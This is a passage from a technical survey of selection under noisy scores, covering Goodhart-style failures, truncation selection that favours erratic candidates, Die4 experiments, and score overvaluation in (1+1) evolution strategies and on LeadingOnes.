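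Zhang and colleagues also prove that when a program picks the best of K answers, the expected winning score grows no faster than a power of log K, even for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores. They conclude that this method avoids the severe failure possible in training. But the bound applies only to the reported score, which can keep growing slowly after the true value has stopped growing or begun to fall.

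The assumption that errors are independent of true values is harder to defend than any assumption about tails. A reviewer of *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* calls it implausible, because a measure typically tracks the goal well in the circumstances it was chosen for and poorly elsewhere. The essay acknowledges that errors and true values are related in practice. It is about rating research plans, where more ambitious plans can have larger effects and are also harder to judge. The relation can also be favourable, since a formal proof may be both an excellent result and easy to check.

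Even light-tailed errors can limit the gain from selecting harder if they depend on the true values. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values are standard normal and every score is unbiased. Candidates with true values between −1 and 1 receive a normal error with a standard deviation of 2, and the evaluator scores all others exactly. If every candidate's error came from that normal distribution, selecting harder would raise the expected true value without limit. In the example it can't, because a mediocre candidate with an error of 7, though rare, is much more common than a candidate whose true value is 8. Nearly all the candidates above a high threshold are therefore mediocre ones with large positive errors. Kwa and colleagues state that the expected true value tends to 0. The limit is actually 1, because the better mediocre candidates need smaller errors to pass the threshold,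 but their conclusion still holds that removing the errors of the best candidates makes extreme selection far less effective. Other forms of dependence can make the selected candidates worse than random ones, even when the evaluator is unbiased.

Many scores also have a fixed range. The share of 64 questions answered correctly, for example, lies between 0 and 1, and a bounded quantity cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues point out that a reward model's output is technically bounded too, because the model accepts only a finite number of inputs. They count an error as heavy-tailed in practice if it can become large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

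Bounding the score rules out the theorem's limit but not the decline in the fault example, where the error was never more than 20. A bound can even make the decline worse. Suppose every faulty evaluation returns the maximum score, which no sound evaluation reaches. The faulty candidates then tie, so their true values no longer affect which of them wins. The winner's expected true value is still 1.39 with ten candidates, but it falls to 0.92 with a hundred and almost to zero with a thousand, and it never recovers. The errors here depend on the true values, because a worse candidate needs a larger error to reach the maximum score.

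Capping scores discards useful information when the large values are real. Programmers who train game-playing systems routinely limit each change in score to between −1 and 1. Kwa and colleagues warn that the same limit would not train a share-trading program to account for very large gains or losses.

### Selection over many generations

In a search that runs for many generations, even light-tailed errors can make strong selection counterproductive. One sign of this comes from an algorithm that adds one offspring to its population in each generation and removes the member with the lowest score. Its task is to find a string of bits that are all ones, and a string's true value is its number of ones. *Analysis of Evolutionary Algorithms in Dynamic and Stochastic Environments* (2018), a survey, reports that with a large enough population the algorithm finds the solution efficiently when the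 errors are uniform, but that it fails when they are two-sided exponential.

The difference depends on whether errors have a lower limit. If they do, a large population will almost always contain some inferior string whose error is within one point of that limit. That string scores below the best string however low the best string's error is, so the algorithm keeps the best one. Exponential errors have no lower limit, so the best string eventually gets the lowest score and is lost. These errors would be harmless in a single round, since their density is log-concave, but over many generations the search also needs to keep the good strings it has found.

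Mallein and colleagues studied how this depends on selection strength, using their model of inherited genotypes and noisy phenotypes. In evolutionary search, the genotype corresponds to a solution's true performance and the phenotype to its score. Each generation has N offspring. The N^γ with the highest phenotypes become the parents of the next generation, and each has N^(1−γ) offspring. A child's genotype differs from its parent's by a random mutation, and no parent survives into the next generation.

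A smaller exponent γ means stronger selection. If N is 10,000, the program keeps 1,000 parents at γ = 3/4, 100 at γ = 1/2 and 10 at γ = 1/4.

In simulations with N = 100,000, the average genotype rose at a steady speed per generation, which Mallein and colleagues compared across many noise levels and values of γ. When the noise was large compared with the mutations, the genotype rose fastest at an intermediate selection strength, and keeping fewer parents slowed it down. They call selection weaker than this optimum "selection of the fittest" and selection stronger than it "selection of the luckiest", and they regard the latter as a case of Goodhart's law. They found the same pattern with two-sided exponential and normal distributions.

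Both distributions are log-concave, so for any given set of offspring, a stricter cut gives survivors with a higher average genotype, as the single-round theory predicts. A breeder who looked only one generation ahead would always choose the stricter cut. The harm appears later, because the cut also determines which exceptional genotypes remain for the next generation to build on.

For exponential distributions, Mallein and colleagues derived the best selection strength in the limit of very large populations. Let μ be the spread of the mutations divided by the spread of the noise, and let m be the whole-number part of 1/μ. The critical value is

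γ_c = m/(m + 1) × (1 − μ/(2 − mμ))

When the noise is exactly m times as spread out as the mutations, γ_c simplifies to (m − 1)/(m + 1). With 10,000 offspring, the best number of parents to keep is about 22 if the noise has twice the spread of the mutations (γ_c = 1/3), about 100 if it has three times the spread (γ_c = 1/2), and about 1,900 if it has ten times the spread. If the mutations are more spread out than the noise, γ_c is 0. Selection then cannot be too hard in this model, and the fastest population keeps a small, fixed number of parents however large N is.

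### Why the best genotype is lost

Consider noise with three times the spread of the mutations. The largest of N exponential mutations is about log N times the typical size, so log N times the mutation scale makes a natural unit of distance. (The natural logarithm of 10,000 is 9.2.) The limiting formulas then give these positions, all measured from the best genotype among the current parents:

| Parents kept from 10,000 | Best offspring's genotype | Phenotype needed to survive | Best surviving genotype |
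|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | +0.75 | +1.75 | +0.25 |
| 100 | +0.50 | +0.50 | +0.50 |
| 1,000 | +0.25 | −0.25 | +0.25 |

The last column is also the speed, since in the long run the whole population advances at the same rate as its best members.

With only ten parents, each has 1,000 offspring, and the best parent's best child is far ahead at +0.75. But the ten highest phenotypes out of 10,000 all belong to individuals with large boosts from noise, which raises the threshold to +1.75. The best child needs a boost of 1 to reach it, which has a probability of roughly N^(−1/3), or about 1 in 22 when N is 10,000. Children with slightly worse genotypes need a slightly larger boost, but there are far more of them, so some get it. The best of these survivors is only at +0.25, and any gain beyond that is lost.

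With a thousand parents, the threshold is below the best parent's genotype, and the best child passes without help from noise. But each parent has only ten offspring, so the best child is only at +0.25. With a hundred parents, the threshold equals the best child's genotype, and the program produces the best offspring it can while still keeping them.

Mallein and colleagues state that, in the limit of large N, the best genotype is never selected on the strong side of the critical value and always selected on the weak side. In the example with ten parents (γ = 1/4), the best child's chance of surviving falls towards zero slowly as the number of offspring grows. It is still about 1 in 22 with 10,000 offspring and 1 in 100 with a million.

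A search can lose much of its speed by keeping only one parent. All the offspring then start from the same genotype, so each generation's progress is the winner's mutation. With exponential noise of three times the spread, the winner's expected mutation approaches 0.75 times the mutation scale as the number of offspring grows, and further offspring only make the winner's score luckier. The limiting formula for 100 parents out of 10,000 gives a speed of about 4.6 on the same scale, because a larger group can preserve several rare mutations and build on them in later generations.

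Strong selection also makes the survivors close relatives. The researchers measured this by the average number of generations back to the most recent common ancestor of two random individuals, which they estimated using a similar model that can be solved exactly. On the strong-selection side of the critical value, this average is about 1/μ generations, or three in the present example, regardless of population size, while on the weak-selection side it grows in proportion to log N. A population whose members all descend from one recent ancestor has little variety to fall back on if that ancestor was merely lucky.

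In simulations with γ fixed at 1/2 and N at 10 million, diversity fell as the noise decreased, reached its lowest point near the critical line, and then rose again as the noise decreased further. In the limiting model, the speed, by contrast, increases with lower noise on the strong side of the critical value and stays the same on the weak side, where it depends only on γ.

### How far the result carries over

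Mallein and colleagues derive their equations informally, by estimating how many individuals there are at each level, so their model has weaker mathematical support than a closely related one. Desmarais, Schertzer and Talyigás (2025), in *K-Branching Random Walk with Noisy Selection*, analysed that related model, in which the program draws survivors at random, with chances that grow exponentially with true fitness. They proved that large populations follow the corresponding equations and, for exponential mutations, found the same two regimes separated by the same critical curve. They also showed that a population starting close enough to the steady pattern of advance converges to it.

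As populations grow, they approach the limiting formulas very slowly. In the solvable model, the error in the predicted speed shrinks only as 1/log N on the strong side, and more slowly still on the weak side. Going from ten thousand offspring to a hundred million only halves 1/log N. Mallein and colleagues report that the formula predicts the position of the optimum well in simulations, even where the predicted speeds are fairly inaccurate. The figure of 100 parents from 10,000 is still better treated as an illustration of the pattern than as a recommended setting, especially because the formula applies to exponential noise and only simulations support the normal case.

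Excessive selection slows progress but does not reverse it, because the speed is positive in both regimes. Even the population with ten parents keeps improving, at half the best possible rate. This failure is milder than the one in the fault example, where a larger search returned a worse candidate.

Many evolutionary programs combine parents instead of copying one. Mallein and colleagues tried a version in which each child starts from the average of two parents' genotypes. When the noise had between one and two times the spread of the mutations, an intermediate selection strength was again the best. With more noise than that, the population stopped advancing on the scale of log N at every selection strength. The version without mixing was always faster. But averaging pulls an exceptional genotype back towards the rest, so programs that exchange whole components between parents might behave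 differently.

The model also makes improvement easier than it usually is. Its mutations are as likely to help as to harm, and there is no best possible genotype, so losing an improvement only delays progress. In a search where good changes are rare, losing one could do much more harm. A loop that picks the best of four rewritten instructions is also far too small for a theory of large populations to apply. It has only one parent, and no choice of γ would let it keep a promising rewrite that happened to score badly.

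## How noisy selection comes to favour erratic candidates

In the normal model, and in the populations that Mallein and colleagues simulated, every candidate's score is equally noisy. With real candidates, some scores are noisier than others. One program may give nearly the same result on every run, while another depends on a lucky start and does very well on some runs and badly on others. A score is also noisier if the evaluator tested the candidate on fewer cases.

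Suppose that half the candidates are steady, with a true performance of 70 and noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. The other half are erratic, with a true performance of only 66 and noise of 8 points. All the errors are normal and independent, and the program picks the highest score:

| Candidates | Chance that the winner is erratic | Winner's average score | Winner's average true performance |
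|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 71.7 | 68.7 |
| 10 | 70% | 76.3 | 67.2 |
| 100 | over 99% | 84.0 | 66.0 |

Choosing the best score out of ten is already worse than picking at random, which would give a true performance of 68 on average. This happens because steady candidates rarely get very high scores. To reach 80, a steady candidate needs an error of five standard deviations, which occurs about once in 3.5 million measurements, while an erratic candidate needs an error of only 1.75 standard deviations, which occurs about 4% of the time. Harder selection therefore lowers the winner's true performance, even though the errors have light tails.

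This bias matters even when erratic candidates are as good as the others. Emelianov, Gast and colleagues (2020), in *On Fair Selection in the Presence of Implicit Variance*, studied hiring and college admissions where two groups have the same distribution of true quality but the selector can judge one group less precisely. They proved that ranking everyone by raw score selects a larger share of the noisier group than of the other if fewer than half the candidates are selected, and a smaller share if more than half are. The best possible rule reverses both results by shrinking noisy scores further towards the mean. A noisy candidate then needs a higher score than a precise one if fewer than half are selected, and can get in with a lower score if more than half are.

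To see the size of the effect, take a true spread of 3 points, noise of 4 points for half the candidates and 8 for the rest, and keep the top 10% overall:

| Rule | Share kept of the precise half | Share kept of the noisy half | Survivors' real advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest raw score | 4.3% | 15.7% | 2.1 points |
| Same share of each half | 10% | 10% | 2.5 points |
| Highest expected true performance | 15.7% | 4.3% | 2.6 points |

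The middle row shows the main result of Emelianov and colleagues. When quality is normally distributed, keeping the same fraction of each group gives better survivors than ranking by raw score, unless exactly half survive, in which case the two rules are equivalent. A designer only needs to know which candidates belong to the noisier group, not how noisy they are.

### Whether the worse candidates are the noisier ones

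Unequal noise does the most harm when the weaker candidates have more of it. Halim and colleagues list two common models, one in which noise grows with the value of the objective and one in which it shrinks. If a search maximises the objective, the first model does little harm to the choice. The best candidates are also the noisiest, so strong selection favours them for both their value and their noise, although it overstates their scores more. In the second model, the weaker candidates are noisier, which resembles the example with steady and erratic candidates.

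Test scores tend to follow the second pattern once candidates get more than half the questions right. On 25 newly drawn questions, the score of a program that is right 90% of the time has a standard deviation of 6 points, compared with nearly 10 for a program that is right 60% of the time.

*Feedback Over Form* (2026) found a similar pattern in pipelines of small language models that write code. An evolutionary search scored each pipeline once on 25 programming problems, so solving one problem by luck added 4 points. The stronger, specialised models gave more consistent results across repeated runs, while weaker general-purpose pipelines varied more on problems they could only just solve. When the researchers scored the main configurations again and averaged five runs, the results fell by 5–7%. The ordinary optimizer's curse would also lower scores, so the size of the drop does not measure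 the effect of unequal noise. But the pipeline that did best in the repeated tests did not come from the search with the highest score.

### Each selection rule has its own goal

A single round of selection picks an erratic candidate by luck, and a new measurement would usually expose it. One might therefore expect many generations of fresh measurements to correct the mistake. Goschin and colleagues showed that this depends on how the program selects. They compared truncation selection, which keeps the top share θ of the scores, with two other rules:

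- Proportional selection gives each candidate a chance of reproducing in proportion to its score, which must not be negative.
- Tournament selection draws a few candidates at random and copies the one with the highest score, repeating this for every place in the next generation.

The model has an infinite population of a fixed number of types, such as programs with different settings. Each type has its own distribution of scores, and every individual gets a new score drawn from its type's distribution in each generation. There is no mutation, so only the shares of the types change. An infinite population removes chance from the outcome, because if a type has a 4% probability of scoring above 80, exactly 4% of its members do.

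Under proportional selection, a type's share grows in proportion to its average score. If steady candidates average 70 and erratic ones 66, the ratio of steady to erratic grows by a factor of 70/66 each generation, however much the scores vary, so the type with the highest mean eventually takes over. The ratio takes about 39 generations to grow tenfold. Adding 100 to every score would stretch this to about 97 generations without changing the eventual winner. Other transformations can change the winner, because selection maximises the mean of the transformed score. If the program squares the scores first, selection maximises the squared mean plus the variance, which rewards erratic types directly.

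Truncation selection instead favours the type with the highest (1 − θ) quantile, and Goschin and colleagues proved that this type takes over the whole population. The (1 − θ) quantile of a type is the score that its members exceed with probability θ. This is the 90th percentile when the program keeps the top 10%, and the median when it keeps the top half.

The 90th percentile is about 72.6 for the steady type and about 76.3 for the erratic type. A program that keeps the top tenth therefore ends up with only erratic candidates, although their true performance is 4 points lower. If the two types start with equal shares, erratic candidates make up 84% of the population after one generation and over 99% after two. A program that keeps the top half ends up with only steady candidates, because the median is 70 for the steady type and 66 for the erratic type. The outcome switches when the program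 keeps about 25%, because the two types have the same 75th percentile.

The proof follows the cutoff, the lowest score that survives in a given generation. A type grows if more than a share θ of its members beat the cutoff, which means that its own quantile is above the cutoff, and it shrinks if its quantile is below. The argument then has three steps:

1. The cutoff always rises. The types that have just grown are the ones most likely to beat the old cutoff, so in the next generation more than a share θ of the population would pass it. The program has to raise the cutoff to keep the same number.
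2. The cutoff eventually passes the second-highest quantile. Until it does, the type with the highest quantile grows by at least a fixed percentage each generation, and it cannot do so forever, because its share cannot exceed 100%.
3. From then on, every other type has its quantile below the cutoff. Each of them shrinks by at least a fixed percentage per generation, and their shares fall towards zero.

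These steps do not use the mean. If the noise is normal and equally large for every type, the type with the highest mean also has the highest value at every quantile, so selecting by the mean or by any quantile favours the same type. Goschin and colleagues point out that earlier analyses and benchmarks had concentrated on problems of this kind. In one case this was deliberate, to keep results comparable whichever measure participants optimised.

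Instead of copying individuals, the related cross-entropy method keeps a probability distribution over possible solutions, draws a sample, and refits the distribution to the top few per cent. Goschin, Weinstein and Littman (2013), in *The Cross-Entropy Method Optimizes for Quantiles*, showed that with noisy scores this method also maximises a quantile. Their variant, which refits the distribution to favour the highest mean, could improve the solutions.

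### A dice game with three winners

To test the theory, Goschin and colleagues invented a game called Die4. The player rolls a six-sided die repeatedly and adds up the results. The player may stop at any time and keep the total, but a 4 ends the game with a score of zero. Each candidate is a target T, and the player keeps rolling until the total is at least T or a 4 comes up. A higher target gives a higher score when reached, but is reached less often.

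The first experiment allowed only the targets 10, 16 and 22. Their score distributions follow from the rules:

| Target | Chance of a score above zero | Mean score | Median score | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 54% | 6.3 | 10 | 13 |
| 16 | 40% | 7.0 | 0 | 19 |
| 22 | 29% | 6.9 | 0 | 24 |

Each target is best by one of the three measures. Goschin and colleagues ran populations of 100 for 1,000 generations, with occasional mutations from one target to another, and repeated every run 20 times. Truncation selection consistently converged on 22 when it kept the top 10%, and on 10 when it kept the top half. Proportional selection strongly favoured 16 but did not fully converge on it, as expected when the means of 16 and 22 differ by only 2%.

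Tournaments between two candidates also favoured a target of 16 overall, but the population kept changing. With ties broken at random, 16 beats 10 in 53.5% of contests, because it succeeds nearly as often and scores more when it does. For the same reason, 22 beats 16, though only in 50.4% of contests. But 10 beats 22 in 54.8%, because 22 often scores zero. As in rock-paper-scissors, no target beats both of the others, and in the infinite-population model each spreads and declines in turn.

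A second experiment allowed every target from 1 to 64. Targets 17 and 18 tie for the highest mean score, 11 has the highest median, and 42 has the highest 90th percentile. A target of 42 succeeds in just over 10% of games, which is often enough for a rule that keeps the top 10% to favour it. Such a rule therefore selects a player who loses everything in about nine games out of ten and whose mean score is about 4.5, roughly a third below the 7.0 of the best targets.

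The infinite-population theory predicted the results of finite populations fairly well, even though the proof assumes continuous distributions, which dice totals do not have. With 200 individuals and the top half surviving, the predicted target dominated in the vast majority of runs. With the top tenth surviving, the results were very noisy below 400 individuals, and populations needed more than 1,000 to converge on the predicted target. Random error alone caused small populations to miss 42 quite often.

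### A wrong goal and a wrong score

A designer who runs Die4 with strong truncation could learn the exact mean of the winning target by playing it a million times. The reported result would then be accurate, but the target would still be 42. Testing the winner on a held-out set likewise corrects an inflated score but does not fix a search that maximised the wrong quantity. Conversely, with equal noise and a common prior, the candidate with the highest score is the best choice available, even though its score is too high.

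A larger population does not help either. In most noisy searches, having more candidates per generation reduces the role of chance. Here, chance sometimes keeps the population away from the quantile, so adding candidates makes the search converge more reliably on a goal the designer may not want.

The share θ affects how quickly the search progresses and, when candidates differ in how much their results vary, whether selection favours erratic or steady ones. Designers usually choose θ for speed, and a strict cut can be reasonable for that purpose. A program that drops only the worst tenth favours candidates with the highest 10th percentile, which are those whose poor results are not too poor. An erratic candidate with a mean of 74 and noise of 8 points would then lose to the steady one with a mean of 70. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, cite the same effect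 among companies. Where the weakest performers go out of business, selection can eliminate the practice with the highest average performance because its results vary too much.

### When only the best run counts

Designers sometimes want selection to favour variable results. Suppose a player may play ten games of Die4 and keep only the best score. With a target of 22, the player has a 97% chance of scoring at least 22 in one or more games. With a target of 10, no game can score more than 15. The higher target is clearly better for this player, although the two targets give similar mean scores.

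A search for a mathematical construction works the same way, since one success is enough and the failures use up only computing time. This can also affect which search method is best. *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) compared three strategies for evolving programs with language models on five optimisation tasks, varying both the number of independent runs and the length of each run. On one task, the strategy that looked worst with a single run was the best with forty. Large variation between runs could produce such a reversal. If one strategy's runs average 70 with a standard deviation of 2 points and another's average 66 with a standard deviation of 8, the best of forty runs averages about 74 for the first and 83 for the second.

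This argument requires the results themselves to vary, not just their measurement. A player who scores 24 in a game really has 24 points, but an instruction that scored 84% because the evaluator tried it on a handful of easy questions will not keep performing at that level. A program that has only the scores cannot distinguish the two cases, but taking the best of many is useful in the first and misleading in the second.

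For a system in regular use, the average is usually the better goal. Over the long run, the results of an instruction used every day to answer customers' questions will average out to its mean. Where failures are serious, as in jet engine design, the designer may care more about the worst cases than about the average. *Theoretical Analysis of Explicit Averaging and Novel Sign Averaging in Comparison-Based Search* (Morinaga and Akimoto, 2024) makes this choice part of the problem definition. Before the search starts, the designer has to choose whether to optimise the mean, a percentile, or a measure of tail risk such as the average of the worst outcomes.

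### What averaging changes

If the goal is the mean, the obvious step is to measure each candidate several times and select on the average. Averaging K independent scores divides the standard deviation of the noise by √K. For normal noise, the 90th percentile of the averaged score is

mean + 1.28 × (standard deviation of the noise)/√K

As K grows, the second term shrinks and the quantile approaches the mean. Truncation selection still maximises a quantile, but of a narrower distribution. In the example with steady and erratic candidates, four measurements per candidate are enough to put the steady type ahead, by 71.3 to 71.1. If the program keeps the top 1% instead of the top 10%, it needs 13 per candidate.

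The required number grows with the square of the difference in noise and shrinks with the square of the difference in means. In Die4, the targets 16 and 22 have mean scores only 0.14 points apart, but their standard deviations are 8.7 and 10.8. A program that keeps the top tenth would have to average about 350 games per candidate before it preferred 16. For any fixed K, some pairs of candidates have means so close that the more erratic one still wins, although choosing it lowers the mean score only slightly.

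Giving extra measurements to the noisier candidates reduces the imbalance more efficiently. Halim and colleagues set each candidate's maximum number of measurements in proportion to the standard deviation of its scores. If one candidate's noise is four times as large as another's and both use their full allowance, the noise in the noisier candidate's average score is still twice as large. To make the averages equally precise, the program would have to measure the noisier candidate sixteen times as often.

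Some searches score each candidate only once and rely on a larger population to even out the errors. Morinaga and Akimoto show why enlarging the population cannot recover the exact ranking by mean. If single scores put a random pair of candidates in the right order 70% of the time, the rank correlation between the scores and the true means settles at 0.4 as the population grows. The correlation approaches 1 as each candidate is measured more times, provided that the mean is finite.

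That condition fails for Cauchy errors. The average of many is spread just as widely as a single one, so averaging repeated measurements adds work without improving the estimate. Morinaga and Akimoto prove that for noise with even heavier tails, averaging makes the program less likely to rank two candidates correctly. For the Lévy distribution, an extreme case, the average of K errors is spread K times as widely as one error. Morinaga and Akimoto propose sign averaging instead. Under certain conditions, the probability that this method correctly ranks two candidates by their medians approaches one as the number of measurements grows. It does not need a finite mean, but the search then optimises the median.

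## Lucky scores that survive from one generation to the next

Most calculations so far assume that every candidate gets a new score each time the program compares it with others. Many real programs score a candidate once, when they create it, and store the result. If the candidate survives as a parent, its offspring must beat the stored score, including any luck that went into it. A parent's overvaluation is the amount by which its stored score exceeds its true value.

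### How overvaluation builds up

Suppose a loop has one parent and its rewrites never change anything. Every version has a true performance of 70%, the noise has a standard deviation of 4 points, and the loop adopts any rewrite that beats the parent's stored score. The stored score is then the highest so far. It averages 76% after 10 measurements, 80% after 100 and 83% after 1,000. It rises more and more slowly, although no version is better than the first. Replacements also become rare, because a new score beats all 100 earlier ones only about 1% of the time.

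Now suppose that rewrites do differ, and that the parent has a true performance of 70% but a stored score of 80%. A rewrite with a true performance of 73% replaces the parent only if it scores more than 7 points too high, which happens 4% of the time, so the loop misses most improvements of this size. If the loop measured the parent again, the better rewrite would win 70% of the time.

The stored score blocks harmful changes even more effectively than helpful ones. A rewrite with a true performance of 67% beats the stored score only 0.06% of the time, but would beat a fresh measurement of the parent 30% of the time. The loop is about 70 times as likely to accept the better rewrite as the worse one when it uses the stored score, but only 2.3 times as likely when it uses a fresh score.

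Real improvements also reduce the overvaluation. If the rewrite with a true score of 73% is accepted with a measured score of 81%, it is overvalued by 8 points, whereas a rewrite no better than its parent would be overvalued by 11 points at the same measured score.

The same drift occurs in larger populations. *Noise pressure* (2010) shows that normally distributed noise and selection together make a genetic algorithm overestimate the fitness of its population, and that repeated sampling is not enough to eliminate the effect. For example, in the loop whose rewrites change nothing, averaging four measurements of each version halves the noise to 2 points, but after 100 versions the stored score is still 5 points too high. Reducing that error to 1 point would take about 100 measurements of each version. Language-model loops also drift. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) reports recorded gains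 of 6.9 to 9.0 points where careful re-evaluation found changes of between +0.4 and −3.2.

### The long-run balance

In *Local Performance of the (1 + 1)-ES in a Noisy Environment*, Dirk Arnold and Hans-Georg Beyer calculated how large the overvaluation is. In their model, each candidate is a list of n numbers, and its true performance falls with the square of its distance from the best possible point. A mutation adds a small, normally distributed random amount to every number.

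When the number of dimensions, n, is large, nearly all of a random step is at right angles to the direction of the best point, and this part always leads further away. The small remaining part is equally likely to lead towards the best point or away from it. In suitable units, a mutation of step size m therefore changes true performance by a normally distributed amount with mean −m²/2 and standard deviation m. Larger steps give more varied offspring that are worse on average. With n = 40, a gain of one unit reduces the squared distance to the best point by 5%.

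The noise has standard deviation e in the same units. Arnold and Beyer assume that m and e stay constant as the search advances, so the step size shrinks in proportion to the distance to the goal, and the raw noise in proportion to the square of that distance. If the raw noise stayed the same, e would grow as the search approached the goal.

Suppose that the parent has an overvaluation of x and the offspring's score has an error of y. The offspring wins if its true change plus y exceeds x, which has the probability

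Φ((y − x − m²/2)/m)

where Φ is again the probability of a standard normal draw below a given value. If the offspring wins, the new parent's overvaluation is y. If it loses, the overvaluation remains x. Offspring with lucky errors win more often, which pushes the overvaluation up. Offspring that are truly better can win with less luck, which brings it down.

After many generations the two effects balance and the distribution of overvaluation stops changing. Arnold and Beyer approximate this distribution by a normal one and find that its standard deviation equals that of the noise. Its mean X satisfies

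X = 2e² × φ(z) / (d × (1 − Φ(z))), with d = √(m² + 2e²) and z = (X + m²/2)/d

Here φ is again the standard normal density, and 1 − Φ(z) is the share of offspring that replace their parent. Simulations agreed well with the theory. Solving the equations for e = 1 gives these long-run averages per generation:

| Step size m | Success rate, parent re-evaluated | Expected gain | Success rate, old score kept | Expected gain | Overvaluation, old score kept |
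|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 47% | 0.008 | 0.1% | 0.001 | 4.4 |
| 1 | 39% | 0.028 | 4.6% | 0.033 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 21% | 0.053 | 7.4% | 0.081 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3% | 0.017 | 1.5% | 0.023 | 1.2 |

### Fewer successes, more progress

Keeping the old score lowers the success rate at every step size in the table. With a step size of 1, a parent lasts 22 generations on average instead of fewer than three. The search stagnates for long periods, but its expected gain per generation is higher at every step size except the smallest.

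A small measured gain is often due to noise, and on this function the average mutation makes a solution worse. A program that re-evaluates the parent accepts many of these false gains, which sets back the search. Keeping the old score leaves the parent overvalued, so most false gains aren't large enough to replace it. When Arnold and Beyer chose the best step size for each method, keeping the old score was never worse, and it was clearly better under heavy noise. It also needs one measurement per generation instead of two, which roughly doubles its advantage when measurements take most of the effort.

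With more noise, the re-evaluating search can go backwards. At e = 2 and a step size of 2, it loses 0.17 units per generation on average, while the search that keeps old scores gains 0.01. As the noise increases further, a re-evaluating search with a fixed step size approaches a random walk, while the one that keeps old scores stops moving. Stopping is better here because a random walk leads away from the best point.

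Arnold and Beyer also found that if a designer could choose the amount of overvaluation, the ideal would be e², whatever the step size. Hu and Tang's threshold for adopting a rewrite is also e² on this function. The average mutation has an effect of −m²/2, the true spread is m, and the noise variance of a difference between two fresh scores is 2e², so the threshold is (m²/2) × 2e²/m² = e². An overvalued parent therefore provides the kind of safety margin that a careful designer would add.

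However, the margin by which the parent is overvalued is too large. At e = 1 the ideal margin is 1, but the actual margin is 1.5 with a step size of 2 and 4.4 with a step size of 0.5. With a step size of 1, the ideal margin would almost double the expected gain, from 0.033 to 0.062. Arnold and Beyer therefore suggest that re-evaluating the parent occasionally may be better than doing it always or never. The best frequency depends on how accurately the program can control its step size.

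### Rules that adjust the step size

A program usually has to find a good step size during the search, and many use the success rate as a guide. Ingo Rechenberg, a founder of evolution strategies, observed that on the functions he studied the best step size gave a success rate of around one fifth. His rule enlarges the steps if more than a fifth of the offspring succeed and shrinks them if fewer do. In Hans-Paul Schwefel's version, the program checks the rate at regular intervals and multiplies or divides the step size by 0.85.

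The rule relies on smaller steps succeeding more often. This is true without noise, because a very small step is almost as likely to help as to harm, and it is also true if the program re-evaluates the parent, as the second column of the table shows. If the program keeps old scores, the success rate peaks at a moderate step size and falls towards zero for very small steps, because a tiny improvement cannot make up for the lucky error in the parent's old score.

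At e = 1, the success rate never gets near 20%, so the rule always shrinks the steps. Once they are smaller than about 1.5, each reduction lowers the success rate further, which leads to another reduction. Arnold and Beyer calculate that no step size gives a 20% success rate once e exceeds about 0.47. With re-evaluation, the rule remains useful up to about e = 1.2.

Trial runs with 40 variables confirmed the collapse. At e = 0.4 the step-size rule kept the step size in a useful range. At e = 0.8 the step size shrank towards zero, and in a run of 2,000 generations only two of the generations after the 500th brought a real gain. A program that would progress faster by keeping its old scores may therefore still have to re-evaluate so that its step-size rule works.

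### Ignoring the noise on LeadingOnes

The case for keeping old scores is even stronger on a different kind of problem. *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It* (Antipov and Doerr, 2025) studies LeadingOnes, a standard test problem in which a candidate is a string of n bits and its true performance is the number of ones before the first zero. The string 1101, for example, has a true performance of 2. The program has one parent, flips one or more of its bits at random to make an offspring, and replaces the parent with the offspring if the offspring's score is at least as high.

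The noise here comes from the evaluator, which with probability q flips one random bit in a copy of the candidate and scores that copy. The candidate itself does not change, but it receives the score of a neighbouring string.

Dirk Sudholt earlier analysed the program that re-evaluates its parent in every generation. If each evaluation is noisy with probability p, the expected time is about n² times a factor that grows exponentially with pn², until the exponent reaches the order of n. The time stays within a fixed power of n only if p is at most on the order of (log n)/n². For n = 100, that is about one noisy evaluation in 2,000, ignoring constant factors.

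Antipov and Doerr proved that a program that never re-evaluates can cope with a constant rate of noise, however long the string. If the program flips exactly one bit at a time, the expected number of iterations until it finds the all-ones string and scores it correctly is at most

(1 + q)n²/(1 − q)² + 3q/(2(1 − q))

For n = 100, the bound is 10,000 iterations without noise, about 13,600 if a tenth of the evaluations are noisy, and about 60,000 if half are. The bound is loose, by a factor of at least two in the noise-free case.

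### One flipped bit

In an example from Antipov and Doerr, a 100-bit parent string starts with 50 ones and is correctly scored at 50. A mutation flips bit 25 to zero, so the offspring's true value is only 24. During evaluation, however, the noise happens to flip the same bit back, so the offspring scores 50 and replaces the parent.

If the program keeps the score of 50, almost no offspring can replace this parent until a mutation repairs bit 25. An offspring that also loses a 1 from positions 26 to 50 scores 24 and fails to replace the parent, so the 1s in those positions are safe. After about 100 iterations, a mutation repairs bit 25 and restores the full value of 50.

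If the program re-evaluates, the parent's score soon drops to 24. Offspring that lose ones from positions 26 to 50 then also score 24, so the program, which accepts ties, can keep them. Each of these bits is as likely to flip in any iteration as bit 25, so about a third of them will be zeros by the time the program repairs bit 25. On average, only three or four ones will follow bit 25 before the next zero, and the search will resume from about 28 or 29 instead of 50.

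Re-evaluation also allows a second, far more common kind of mistake, in which an unlucky new score makes a good parent look bad and a worse offspring replaces it. If the parent has 50 leading ones out of 100 bits, a noisy evaluation has a 50% chance of lowering the parent's score, but only a 1% chance of hiding one particular zero.

The proof of the bound counts how often the stored score becomes wrong and how long it stays wrong. If the stored score is correct, the chance that it becomes wrong in the next iteration is at most 2q/n, half for scores that are too high and half for scores that are too low. If it is wrong, a suitable mutation followed by a clean evaluation corrects it with a probability of at least (1 − q)/n. An error therefore lasts at most n/(1 − q) iterations on average, and the expected time from one iteration with a correct score to the next is at most

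1 + (2q/n) × n/(1 − q) = (1 + q)/(1 − q)

When its score is correct, the program advances at least one level if it flips the first zero and the evaluation is clean, which happens with probability (1 − q)/n. It therefore needs about n/(1 − q) attempts from a correct score for each level, and there are at most n levels. Multiplying the three quantities gives the main term of the bound.

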